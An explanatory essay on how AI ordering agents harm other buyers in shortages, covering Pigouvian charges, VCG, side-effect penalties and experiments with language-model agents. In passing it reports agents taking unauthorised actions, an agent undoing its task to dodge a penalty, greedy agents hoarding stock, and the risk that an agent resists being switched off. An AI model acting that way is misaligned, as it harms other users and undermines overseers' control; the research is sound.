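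There are also signs of rationing. Gerry Chen, who runs the Taiwanese memory company Team Group, said, "We have contracts but can't get enough volume". *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) reports that the company has to buy the rest on the open market for 30% to 50% more. *Memory chip costs drive smartphone shipments to 14-year low* (Rojas, 2026) reports that component shortages disrupted phone shipments too. *Memory shortage pushes engineers to design around availability* (Evertiq, 2026) describes a survey from Memphis Electronic in which 95% of respondents had changed their suppliers, their designs or both within a year. Memphis Electronic and Team Group both sell memory and may benefit if customers expect a shortage, but the accounts agree with each other.

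Long-term contracts help explain why higher prices have not ended the rationing. About half of all purchases of DRAM, the working memory in phones and servers, have a price cap, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported in 박 (2026), *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*.

The gap between contract and open-market prices is a rough measure of the harm. One common DRAM chip cost $8.70 under contract in October 2025 and $48 in September 2026. If Team Group's premium applied to that chip, the open-market price would be $62 to $72. A firm that can't resell chips and values one more at $50 will still buy it at $48, even though someone else would pay at least $62. A charge for the harm would be about $14 to $24, not the full $39 rise in the contract price. Even $14 to $24 is probably too high, because buyers who can't get enough under contract push up the open-market price.

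Market power may have added to the loss. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron together take 87% of DRAM revenue, and a lawsuit accuses them of colluding to hold back supply. In November a California judge let the case proceed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Judge denies motion to dismiss DRAM price-fixing lawsuit*. The judge found collusion plausible, but it has not been proven. The evidence includes nearly identical questionnaires that all three companies began sending to customers, asking how they planned to use the chips, according to TechSpot's *Samsung, Micron, and SK Hynix are accused of conspiring to inflate RAM* (2026). A supplier acting alone might also ask such questions to catch phantom orders.

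Buyers with little money have probably lost the most. IDC expects makers to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, compared with 533 million in 2025. Some of the missing phones will still be sold at higher prices, but a buyer with only $200 cannot afford them. Uko (2026), in *Industry coalition urges Trump administration to take urgent action*, reports that an industry coalition has also warned of effects on medical equipment. A shortage of chips for that equipment could do far more harm than you would expect from the price of the chips.

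### Charging for the harm

The British economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that people whose decisions harm others should pay a charge equal to the harm done by one more unit. In the two-hospital example, hospital B needs 50 of the supplier's 120 units, so each unit that hospital A takes beyond 70 costs hospital B 50. The charge is therefore

> charge to hospital A = 50 × (units received beyond 70)

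The 50 is the drug's shadow price, meaning what one more unit would be worth to everyone. The shadow price is zero while the supplier has units to spare.

Suppose hospital A does not know exactly how much it will need this week. Each unit saves it 50 if needed and costs 1 to store if not. The table shows how the charge changes each unit's average value to hospital A.

| Unit | Chance that A needs it | Gain without charge | Charge | Gain with charge |
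|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60th | 20% | 9.2 | 0 | 9.2 |
| 70th | 10% | 4.1 | 0 | 4.1 |
| 71st | 9% | 3.6 | 50 | −46.4 |
| 80th | 3% | 0.5 | 50 | −49.5 |
| 81st | 1.5% | −0.2 | 50 | −50.2 |

The charge lowers hospital A's best order from 80 to 70, which still includes a good deal of safety stock. At 70, hospital A pays no charge. If it ordered 80 anyway, it would pay 500, exactly the amount hospital B would lose.

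The same method works in a shortage. If supply falls to 80, the charge starts at hospital A's 31st unit. In the earlier example, hospital A saved 497 by ordering 100 units when it needed 50. With the charge, ordering 100 would cost it 170 more than ordering 50.

A developer can add the charge to the cost that the agent minimises, next to the terms for storage and missing units. The agent then orders as if the hospital had to pay the charge, even if no money changes hands.

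### Rewarding the difference an agent makes

A developer who trains an agent by trial and error can build the harm into its reward instead. The researchers David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed what is now called a difference reward:

> D = G(with the agent) − G(without the agent)

Here G is the value of the whole system, for example the negative of the two hospitals' combined costs. Suppose hospital A turns out to need only 50 units one week. G is −530 if it ordered 80 units and −20 if it ordered 70. Without hospital A and its patients, hospital B would get everything it needs and G would be 0. The ten extra units therefore lower hospital A's reward by 510, although they raise its own costs by only 10.

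The reward amounts to a Pigouvian charge. G with the agent is the agent's own result plus everyone else's, so

> D = (agent's own result) − (others' result without the agent − others' result with it)

The part in brackets is the harm to others.

An agent rewarded with G itself would have trouble learning in a large system. Suppose a thousand other hospitals each have weekly costs that vary by about 100, independently of each other. Their total varies by about 3,200, so a difference of 510 would be hard to detect. In D, any cost that hospital A's order does not affect appears in both terms and cancels out.

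"Without the agent" can also mean that hospital A places some standard order, such as 50 units. This choice does not change which order earns the highest reward, because the agent's actual order does not affect the second term. Side-effect penalties, which the next section covers, need a similar baseline.

Nobody ever observes the second term. A developer with a good simulator can estimate it by running each week twice, once with hospital A's order and once without it, but this requires knowing everyone's costs and how the supplier divides its stock. In a simulator where the supplier never runs out, like the one used to train Alibaba's policy, the two runs would be the same for other buyers.

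### Payments for displacing other buyers

Instead of estimating other buyers' needs, the supplier can ask for them. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, survey ways to make each agent pay for the harm it does to others. Their main tool is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, named after three economists. Each agent i reports how much it would value every possible outcome, written vᵢ. The mechanism picks the outcome a* with the highest total reported value and charges each agent

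> pᵢ = (highest total value the others could have had) − (total value the others get from a*)

or, in symbols,

> pᵢ = max_b Σ_{j≠i} vⱼ(b) − Σ_{j≠i} vⱼ(a*)

where b ranges over all possible outcomes. What an agent gains after paying has the same form as the difference reward.

Suppose supply falls to 80 units and both hospitals need 50, but each unit is worth 50 to hospital A and 80 to hospital B, whose patients are sicker. If both report these values honestly, hospital B gets 50 units and hospital A gets 30. Hospital B pays 1,000, because hospital A goes without 20 units that it values at 50 each. The table shows what would happen if hospital A exaggerated.

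| | A reports 50 a unit | A reports 100 a unit |
|---|---|---|
| A receives | 30 | 50 |
| B receives | 50 | 30 |
| True value to A | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| A's payment | 0 | 1,600 |
| A's net gain | 1,500 | 900 |

By exaggerating, hospital A gets 20 more units, worth 1,000 to it, but has to pay the 1,600 that hospital B loses.

Ng and colleagues extend the method to agents that learn and plan over many periods. In one of their examples, a factory makes one perishable unit in each of two periods. Three agents each want one unit, which is worth 100 to the first, 80 to the second and 60 to the third, but the third arrives only in the second period. The first two get the units and pay 60 each, because the third would have got the second period's unit if either had not taken part.

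In their general version, each agent reports the rewards it expects from an outcome minus the payments it expects to make later. Reporting honestly is then each agent's best choice if the others are honest too. But the proof requires every agent to know exactly how its surroundings will respond, and Ng and colleagues themselves call such assumptions "extreme". The survey then covers methods for agents that have to learn those responses from experience.

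Agents from different developers could also undermine the mechanism. In another of the survey's examples, a treasure is worth 100 to one agent and 90 to another. The first agent correctly predicts that it would have to pay 90, so it subtracts that amount and reports a value of 10. The second agent reports its full value of 90 and gets the treasure, even though the first agent values it more. Buyers would therefore have to agree on what a report should include before their software could take part.

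### When needs are private or exaggerated

Ng and colleagues say a Pigouvian charge needs an authority that can set it "quite accurately". This requirement seems too strict for precautionary orders like hospital A's. The 71st unit is worth only 3.6 to the hospital, so a charge of 5 or 500 would stop it at 70 units just as well as a charge of 50.

Knowing where the charge should start is more important. If the supplier starts it at 80 units instead of 70, hospital A takes ten units too many and hospital B loses 500. If the supplier starts it at 60, hospital A gives up ten units of safety stock worth less than 100 to it in total. The supplier can estimate the right starting point from hospital B's past orders, and if unsure should start the charge too early rather than too late.

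The size of the charge matters when both hospitals urgently need the same units. If a missing unit costs hospital B 80 and hospital A 50, a charge of 45 will not stop hospital A from taking units that hospital B needs more.

Trading purchase rights can set the right price without anyone having to calculate it. If each hospital receives rights to 60 of the 120 units, hospital B has 10 more than it needs and can sell them to hospital A for about 4 each, which again leaves hospital A with 70 units. Ng and colleagues note this approach works well only if trading is cheap. It also favours buyers with more money.

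Competing firms may not want to reveal their needs, and exchanging sensitive data through shared software can break competition law. The survey describes a version of VCG that chooses the outcome partly at random, so that outsiders can infer little about any one buyer from the result. Reporting honestly is still in each buyer's interest, but the mechanism will sometimes choose a slightly worse outcome. The payments also need some random noise, because they too depend on everyone's reports.

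A charge that exists only inside hospital A's software is easier to exploit. Hospital B could claim to need 70 units instead of 50. The charge would then start at hospital A's 51st unit, and hospital A would give up its safety stock while hospital B paid nothing for the false claim. The best defense is to make buyers pay for what their claims take from others, as VCG does, or to rely on records of what they have used. Buyers could still inflate their records over time, and groups of them might coordinate their reports, although the survey includes a variant that resists collusion.

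VCG also works less well for stock that somebody already owns. Suppose hospital A has a spare unit worth 50 to it and 80 to hospital B. In one of the survey's solutions, hospital B pays 50, hospital A receives 80, and a third party has to cover the 30 difference.

### When supply changes suddenly

A correct charge can quickly become wrong when supply changes. Suppose supply falls from 120 units to 80 on Monday, but the supplier does not update the charge until Friday. On Tuesday, Hospital A's agent, still using the old charge, orders 70 units and predicts no harm to other buyers. Hospital B needs 50 units but gets only 10, and the shortage of 40 costs it 2,000.

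The supplier could avoid the delay by publishing a rule instead of a price. For example, a unit might carry no charge while the remaining stock covers other buyers' usual orders, and a charge of 50 once it no longer does. Ordering software could apply the rule to each order as it arrives.

But if buyers can see that a charge is about to start, they have a reason to order before it does. The supermarket stores in Shanghai did much the same when they saw the warehouse running low. Raising the charge gradually as a shortage becomes more likely would reduce the gain from ordering a day early, though it would also warn buyers who had not yet noticed the problem.

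Long-term contracts deliberately slow price changes, as the price caps on memory chips do, and give buyers some of the insurance that the market otherwise lacks. A seller could keep that protection and still discourage waste by offering to buy units back at the open-market price. A firm with a cap of $48 would then pay $48 for each chip it needs, but would give up $62 or more for each unneeded chip it keeps.

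### When rivals do not pay

A firm whose agent counts harm to others may lose out to one whose agent doesn't. Hospital A gives up ten units, worth about 20 to it in total, by stopping at 70. If a third hospital takes those ten units as a precaution, hospital B is still 10 short, and hospital A has lost its extra protection without helping B.

Hospital A might accept a loss this small, especially if hospital B would do the same in return. But in a severe shortage, giving up ten units that hospital A needs would cost it 500. Voluntary charges are therefore most likely to fail during severe shortages, when other buyers most need them.

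Competing buyers could agree to apply the same charge, but competition authorities might reasonably see an agreement to buy less as a cartel. In the bidding experiment by Yao and colleagues, cooperation mainly let agents pay the operator less. An agreement limited to genuine shortages would be easier to defend, because it would not reduce demand at other times.

The problem does not arise when one company owns all the buyers. The Shanghai chain owned all 73 competing stores, so it could have put a charge for scarce stock into its ordering software without helping a rival. It would also have had to change the staff's bonuses, because the staff could override the software. Separate firms have no common owner, so the supplier or a government would have to apply the charge to all of them.

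## Penalising side effects when the environment is a market

The charges in the last section work only if somebody knows roughly how much other buyers need. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) proposed several rewards meant to work without that knowledge. These rewards discourage an agent from changing its surroundings more than its task requires. The researchers tested them on small grid puzzles, which are much easier settings than a market.

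### An objective that covers only the task

Suppose a robot is rewarded only for crossing a room quickly. If a vase stands on the shortest path, the robot will knock it over, because breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward. This is the side-effects problem. A designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but cannot list everything else the robot should leave alone. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) quotes a 2016 paper in which Amodei and colleagues warned that an objective focused on one aspect of the world may "implicitly express indifference" to the rest. Amodei and colleagues saw avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding "negative externalities". Hospital A's order for 80 units causes such an externality.

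Language models cause side effects too. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. In 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal, the model also took an action nobody had authorised. The coding agents in *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) completed over 95% of their tasks, but only 37% without unintended harm. But Hospital A's order would pass a test for unauthorised actions, just as it would pass the usual purchasing controls.

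Most of the proposed remedies have the same form:

> reward = task reward − β × (change from a baseline)

The baseline is the state of the world used for comparison, such as what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The weight β sets how much a change from the baseline counts against the agent. With a suitable weight, a robot will walk round the vase, which takes only a few extra steps, but a robot cook will still break eggs to make an omelette.

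### Penalising lost options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measured change by the options an agent destroys:

> change = average over all states of max(0, reachability from the baseline − reachability now)

In the simplest version, reachability is 1 if the agent can still reach a state and 0 if it can't. Breaking a hundred vases makes more states unreachable than breaking one, so the penalty is larger.

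The choice of baseline matters a good deal. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry diner. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the dish off the belt, because the penalty counted an eaten dish as a lost option, no matter who ate it. On a scale from 0 (the unwanted behaviour) to 1 (the best possible), this agent scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. When the baseline was what would have happened if the agent did nothing, the agent left the sushi alone and scored close to 1.

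In the two-hospital example, the states could be the number of units left in the supplier's stock, from 0 to 120. If hospital A cannot return goods, an order for q units makes the q highest of these 121 levels unreachable, so the penalty is β × q/121. With β set to 484, the penalty is 4 per unit ordered. The table compares this penalty with a charge of 50 for each unit hospital B lacks.

| Hospital A's order | Hospital B is short | Penalty on any change in stock | Charge for B's shortage |
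|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| 70 | 0 | 280 | 0 |
| 80 | 10 | 320 | 500 |

The penalty on stock applies mostly to units that hospital A needs and that nobody else would miss. It happens to produce the right order size here, because the 70th unit is worth 4.1 to hospital A and the 71st is worth 3.6. But the agent would order 70 units whether hospital B needed none that week or 100.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value most. If only stock levels up to 50 counted, the penalty would start at hospital A's 71st unit, as it should. But the developer would then have to know what hospital B needs, and the method was meant to avoid requiring that knowledge.

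### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. The designer gives the agent a set of extra goals, which can be random. For each goal i, Qᵢ is the most the agent could expect to achieve if it took an action and pursued that goal from then on:

> penalty = sum over goals of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|
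>
> reward = task reward − λ × penalty / scale

The scale is the sum of the Qᵢ for doing nothing. In a puzzle where the careless route leaves a crate permanently stuck in a corner, five random goals were enough to prevent that side effect. An action that ruins many goals will probably also ruin the goal the designer forgot to mention.

The penalty also counts gains in what the agent can do, so that an agent does not benefit from making itself harder to switch off. An agent that buys 30 spare units can do more later. The penalty would therefore discourage stockpiling, but just as strongly when supply was ample as when it was scarce.

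The penalty could also miss the harm to hospital B. Suppose one of the extra goals is for hospital B to have 50 units. After hospital A buys 80, its agent could still achieve that goal by sending ten units over. Its ability to achieve the goal has not fallen, so the goal adds no penalty, even though the agent does not intend to send any units. If the agent had no way to pass units on, this goal would add a penalty once hospital A bought more than 70.

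### Leaving room for future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, gave the agent a bonus for remaining able to do other jobs afterwards:

> bonus = β × (average of γⁿ over possible future tasks)

n is the number of steps a task would take, and γ is slightly below 1, so a task that has become slow adds less to the bonus and an impossible one adds nothing. The agent receives the full bonus when it finishes its current task and a small fraction of it at each earlier step.

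With this bonus alone, the sushi problem returns, because eaten food can't be used in future tasks. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compared the agent with an imaginary copy that had followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, and used the larger of the two values of n. The agent then earns nothing for a task that the copy could not do. The table shows how often per episode each agent interfered with the sushi or caused a side effect.

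| | Takes the sushi | Breaks the vase | Jams the box | Jams boxes while collecting two coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Bonus for being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future-tasks bonus, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future-tasks bonus with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The perfect result in the last row comes from an exact calculation, which ran out of memory on a puzzle with three coins. An agent using a neural-network approximation could handle that puzzle but still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no bonus. A drug market has far more possible states than any of these puzzles.

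Without a baseline, hospital A's agent would have a reason to keep the drug from hospital B, because units that hospital B's patients use are unavailable for the agent's own future tasks. The baseline removes that reason, but the bonus still measures what hospital A's agent could do later, even though the aim is to prevent harm to hospital B.

### Counting other agents' welfare

Alamdari and colleagues put the others' results into the reward directly:

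> reward = α₁ × (own reward) + α₂ × (expected reward of others)

In their main version, the agent receives the second part when it finishes. They also tested a version in which two agents act at the same time. Each has to fetch wood, a hammer and the only key to a factory, then build a box and leave. One agent learns with α₁ = 1, while the other follows fixed rules.

| α₂ | Learning agent | Other agent | Total |
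|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

A selfish agent walks off with the key. By returning it, the agent would lose 1 and spare the other agent a loss of 90, so even a very small α₂ is enough to make it do so. When α₂ is above 1, the learning agent lets the other go first, which moves the loss from one agent to the other without reducing it.

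The two hospitals are similar. The 71st unit is worth 3.6 to hospital A and 50 to hospital B, so any α₂ above about 0.07 stops hospital A at 70 units. This penalty is close to charging hospital A for the harm to hospital B, and it requires the same knowledge of hospital B's needs.

In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) had an agent estimate how good another agent's situation was by imagining that the two had swapped places. Hospital A's agent would then put hospital B's loss from a missing unit at 50, the same as hospital A's. That estimate would be too low if hospital B's patients were sicker.

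*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a shared kitchen where a robot cook should not finish the milk if others might need it. One version of the reward counts only losses that leave others worse off than they were at the start, so the agent earns nothing extra for making somebody better off.

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested how an agent that serves one user affects a bystander. They trained assistants on 400 random grid layouts and measured how much the bystander's actions determined what happened next. The trained assistants left the bystander with less control than an assistant acting at random did in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the trained assistant's abilities and objective.

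This measure would suit the hospitals better than one based on hospital A's own abilities. Suppose hospital B orders between 40 and 50 units, depending on its patients. If hospital A has taken 80, hospital B gets 40 units whichever amount it orders, so its choice no longer matters. If hospital A has taken 70 or fewer, hospital B gets its full order.

Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant equally for the user's control and the bystander's. This increased the bystander's control in 52% of the 106 layouts where an assistant that served only the user had harmed the bystander, and had no significant effect in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly. They acknowledge that the method gives developers no way to decide how much weight each person should get.

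### When a rival would have bought the same units

In a market, other buyers react to what the agent leaves. Suppose hospital A already has 70 units, hospital B has received 40 of the 50 it needs, and ten are left. Hospital A and a third hospital, C, both want those ten as a precaution, and hospital A orders first. If it had held back, hospital C would have bought them. Hospital B ends up ten units short and loses 500 either way, so hospital A's measured harm is zero and neither agent is penalised. If hospital C had ordered first, its measured harm would also have been zero.

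Turner and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing at that step, partly to allow for other agents' responses. Here, that response makes the penalty disappear. A developer could instead hold hospital C's order at zero in the comparison, so that whichever hospital took the ten units would be responsible for the full 500. Like a charge, this helps hospital B only if every buyer's agent follows the same rule.

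Doing nothing may also be a poor baseline. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out that a self-driving car that does nothing on a motorway will probably crash. Similarly, a hospital that orders nothing leaves its own patients without the drug. And if the hospital had never ordered the drug, the supplier might have built a smaller factory, so using that as the baseline could make almost any order look harmless.

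### A thousand orders for one extra unit

Suppose 1,000 pharmacies and a hospital share a supplier that has 500 units more than they need in total. Each pharmacy's agent orders one extra unit. The hospital orders last and goes 500 units short, which costs it 25,000. How much of this is due to any one pharmacy depends on the comparison:

| Comparison for each pharmacy | Harm per pharmacy | Sum over all pharmacies |
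|---|---|---|
| No other pharmacy orders extra | 0 | 0 |
| All the others order extra, as they did | 50 | 50,000 |
| Average over every sequence in which they could have ordered | 25 | 25,000 |

If each agent assumes that it acts alone, the penalty prevents nothing. A penalty of 50 per agent adds up to twice the damage, but it gives the right incentive because one fewer order would save the hospital 50. A penalty of either 25 or 50 would deter a pharmacy from buying an extra unit worth about 3 to it. But if all the agents respond to last week's penalty at once, they will all stop ordering extra, find that they are doing no harm, and start again.

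Harm is harder to assign to individual buyers when it occurs only past a threshold. Suppose the hospital must close a ward if it is short by at least 400 units. If one pharmacy cancels its extra order, the shortage falls from 500 to 499 and the ward still closes. By the comparison that worked before, no pharmacy has contributed to the closure.

The measurement can also miss small effects. Lindner and colleagues explain that where every action changes many things, a strong penalty stops the agent from acting and a weak one allows real harm. An order in a market can shift prices, forecasts and other firms' orders, so an ordering agent could easily face this problem. One proposed remedy is to describe the world in less detail. But if the agent records the supplier's stock only to the nearest 100 units, an order for one extra unit will usually leave the record unchanged, even though 1,000 such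 orders would empty the warehouse.

*Worse Together* (2026) found that giving each user a separate agent can itself lead to worse results for the group. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists responsibility as an unsolved problem when no single AI system caused the harm. For the pharmacies, limiting the total number of extra units would be simpler than dividing up the blame.

### Undoing useful work

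A penalty can also lead an agent to undo what it was supposed to achieve. In another test by Krakovna and colleagues in 2018, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. When the penalty measured change against what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, an intact vase counted as a change, because the vase would otherwise have broken. Some versions of the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

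A purchasing agent could do the same. Suppose hospital A rewards its agent for signing up a new supplier, and the baseline is a world without the contract. The agent could collect the reward and then cancel the contract to stop the penalty.

Comparing each action only with doing nothing at that moment removes this incentive, but it also removes the incentive to repair damage. Suppose hospital A's agent signs a four-week contract for 80 units a week, which will leave hospital B ten units short each week. The agent is penalised 2,000 when it signs. From then on the contract is part of the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by cancelling it, even though cancelling would prevent hospital B's remaining shortages. The agent would have a reason to cancel if the baseline were a world in which it had never signed.

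Krakovna and colleagues recommended that second baseline in 2020, together with a reward for every state in which the task is complete. The hospital would then reward its agent for each week the new supplier delivered, rather than for signing the contract. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to resist being switched off, and they consider the problem unsolved.

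### Setting the weight

In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that performed best on a score hidden from the agent. That score included the side effects, so they had to know in advance what the agent should avoid. In 2020 they used the highest weight that still let the agent complete its task. If a fault cut the drug supply to 80 units, that rule would let hospital A take its full 50 and leave hospital B 30. With attainable utility preservation, a weight that is too high can stop the agent from completing its task. In Turner and colleagues' puzzles, finishing the task ended every other opportunity, so the penalty equalled the weight, λ. The reward for finishing was therefore 1 − λ, and an agent with λ above 1 never finished.

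Another approach is to let the agent do worse at its own task, up to a limit, to avoid side effects. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) calls this limit slack. With slack, the developer doesn't have to convert harm to patients into the same units as storage costs. A slack of about 20 a week would let hospital A give up the ten units beyond 70. In a severe shortage, when hospital A needs every unit, the same slack would achieve almost nothing. Saisubramanian and colleagues say the method is unsuitable where safety is at stake, because it puts the agent's own task first.

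A recent extension of attainable utility preservation adjusts the weight as the agent works. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use the rule

> new weight = old weight + η × (harm − target)

With η = 0.1 and a target of 10%, the weight rises by 0.09 after a harmful action and falls by 0.01 after a harmless one. Overman and Bayati tested this on language models playing a text adventure with ethical choices. The violation rate fell from 21.5% to 10.9%, close to the target. The average game score also fell, from 54 to 49, but that drop could be due to chance.

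The rule controls how often harm occurs in the long run, so it is poorly suited to rare disasters, as Overman and Bayati acknowledge. It also needs a reliable record of harm. Hospital A's weight would rise after a shortage that hospital C caused, and would fall if nobody reported a shortage that hospital A caused.

Using a language model to detect the harm may not help much. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tested ten models as judges of other agents' work on computers. The best one correctly labelled 24.1% of 232 harmful side effects, compared with 77.7% of critical mistakes. It may have detected some of the remaining side effects but labelled them as a different kind of error. The supplier's count of hospital B's unfilled orders would be a better record of the harm, as long as hospital B has no reason to inflate its orders.

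## Training, instructing and limiting ordering agents

Researchers have tested most of the penalties in the last section only on simple puzzles and games. They have tested more direct methods on ordering agents: training the model on the costs that follow its orders, changing its instructions or information, and limiting what it can spend. These methods can make orders much steadier, which helps anyone who shares a supplier. It is less clear whether they stop an agent from taking supply that a rival needs more.

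### Training one model to run every tier

Long and colleagues trained Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, to play the beer game. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of trial-and-error learning that repeats four steps:

1. The model plays several complete games, running all four tiers in each, with random customer demand.
2. The program adds up the costs that followed each order.
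3. It compares each order with the orders that the same tier placed in the same week of the other games. An order's advantage is the amount by which its cost was below average, divided by the standard deviation of the costs.
4. It adjusts the model to make orders with a positive advantage more likely and orders with a negative one less likely. A penalty stops the model from drifting too far from its original version.

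For example, the wholesaler might place these orders in week 10 of four games:

| Order | Cost from week 10 on | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 300 | 0 |
| 8 | 200 | +1.07 |
| 12 | 250 | +0.53 |
| 30 | 450 | −1.60 |

After this comparison, the model becomes more likely to order 8 or 12 cases and less likely to order 30. A single comparison is unreliable because the wholesaler may have had more stock in some games than in others, but these differences should average out over many games.

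The table below compares the trained model with the untrained one over 30 games, and with an untrained model under a spending limit. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the cost divided by its mean.

| Qwen-3 4B | Mean cost | Coefficient of variation | Worst game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Untrained, with a spending limit | about 1,240 | 12% | about 1,570 |
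| Trained | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

Training also removed most of the variation in orders between runs at all four tiers. No order reached 100 cases, but some could still have been many times larger than the 8 cases a week that customers bought.

Long and colleagues call this training with system-level rewards, meaning a score based on the whole chain's costs. But they tried four versions of the reward, and the published results come from the one that worked best, which scored each agent on its own costs from that week on. The system-level part was the single model that all four tiers shared and trained. A likely reason the chain's total cost worked less well is that it also reflects what the other three tiers did, which makes the effect of one order harder to detect.

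When Long and colleagues trained a separate model for each tier of the supply chain on that tier's own costs, the chain did worse than with untrained models. They conclude that local objectives do not produce coordination. However, their best shared model also learned from each tier's own costs, so the failure probably had more to do with training the models separately than with basing the reward on local costs.

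None of this training taught the model to leave supply for buyers outside the chain, because the game has no such buyers. If two chains shared one brewery, even a reward based on one chain's total cost would favour taking beer from the other chain.

### Spending limits, shared data and wording

A spending limit needs no training. Long and colleagues capped each agent's total spending in the 25-week game at twice total customer demand. Customers buy 184 cases, so an agent can order at most 368 if each case counts as one unit of spending. The limit allows an occasional large order but stops an agent that keeps placing them.

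In a 20-week game, they tested a spending limit on other models and also tried showing every tier the current week's customer demand. The table shows the change in the chain's total cost.

| | Spending limit | Current customer demand | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | −25% | −18% | −25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | −41% | −25% | −49% |
| GPT-4o mini | −39% | −38% | Not reported |

Giving agents more data did not always help. Five weeks of demand history with an analysis of its volatility cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69%, but the newer models did worse with these than with the current demand figure alone. Information about stock and goods on the way had limited benefits and often made the bullwhip effect worse. Costs fell when agents shared stock data in an experiment by Jiang and colleagues, but the instructions also changed, so the shared data may not explain the whole drop.

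Prompt wording had equally uneven effects. Long and colleagues replaced an instruction to minimise total costs with one to minimise the weighted average of backlog and holding costs, which cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 44%. They call the effect on more advanced models negligible, but in their results costs fell by 15% for Llama 4 Maverick and rose by 22% for GPT-5 mini. A firm therefore cannot assume that a prompt that works for one model will work for its successor.

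### Training against a rival

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained agents that compete for the same goods. In one game, two agents divide hats, books and balls over several rounds. Each kind of item is worth either 1 or 10 to each agent, and both know the values. If the agents ask for more than there is, the game divides the items in proportion to their requests, as the supplier did with hospitals A and B.

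Suppose there are 10 hats, worth 10 points each to one agent and 1 point each to the other. If the first agent takes them all, the combined score is 100. If both ask for all 10, each gets five, and the combined score is only 55. In every model family Piche and colleagues used, agents trained on their own reward learned to ask for the maximum of everything, even items they valued less.

They also trained agents on the sum of both agents' rewards and compared the results in a second game, where the agents can exchange messages before dividing coins. The table shows average points per round.

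| Trained on | Playing a similar agent | Playing a selfish agent | The selfish agent's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward (selfish) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Reciprocal method | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained on the sum of all agents' rewards did best with each other and worst against a selfish agent. Hospital A would also do badly if it limited its orders while a rival kept stockpiling.

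The reciprocal method, called Advantage Alignment, adds a term to the advantage that GRPO uses:

> score = own advantage + β × (own recent advantages) × (other agent's advantage)

The weight β sets how much the extra term counts. If the agent has been doing well, the term favours actions that help the other agent, and if it has been doing badly, the term favours actions that hurt the other agent. The trained agents learned to cooperate, to retaliate against greedy requests and to cooperate again once the other agent did. When Piche and colleagues trained a new selfish agent against one of them, the new agent learned to cooperate because cooperating brought the highest reward.

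Training with this method requires the other agent's rewards, which a competing firm is unlikely to share, though a simulator could estimate them. Two of the eight training runs still produced greedy agents, and the method failed completely on a model from another family. The games had only two players.

The reciprocal agents also took advantage of agents that always cooperated, earning 134 points to the cooperators' 103 in the game with hats. Hospital B, which orders only what it needs and never retaliates, could lose out in the same way.

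### Twenty retailers and one supplier

In *Market-Bench*, Zheng, Duan and colleagues (2026) had 20 language models run competing retailers that bid for stock from one supplier and then sold it to shoppers. Each retailer tried to maximise its own profit. In one sample bid, Gemini 2.5 Pro asked for 110 of the 200 units of each of the two cheapest products. An equal share would have been 10 units of each.

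A few retailers got much of the stock. OpenAI's o3 filled 42% of its customers' demand and Gemini 2.5 Pro filled 22%, but 17 of the 20 retailers filled less than 10%. One model never submitted a valid bid.

These figures overstate the harm to shoppers, who could often buy from another retailer when one ran out. Total demand was 5% below total supply. The experiment shows that some agents can shut others out of a market, but it does not measure how many shoppers went without as a result.

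### Agents that share a lake

GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the best-known test of whether language models can share a scarce resource. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes it as having five copies of one model harvest a common resource, such as fish in a lake. Under the rules given in *Theory of Scene* (2026), the lake holds up to 100 units, and whatever the agents leave doubles before the next round. The game ends after 12 rounds, or earlier if the stock falls below 5 units.

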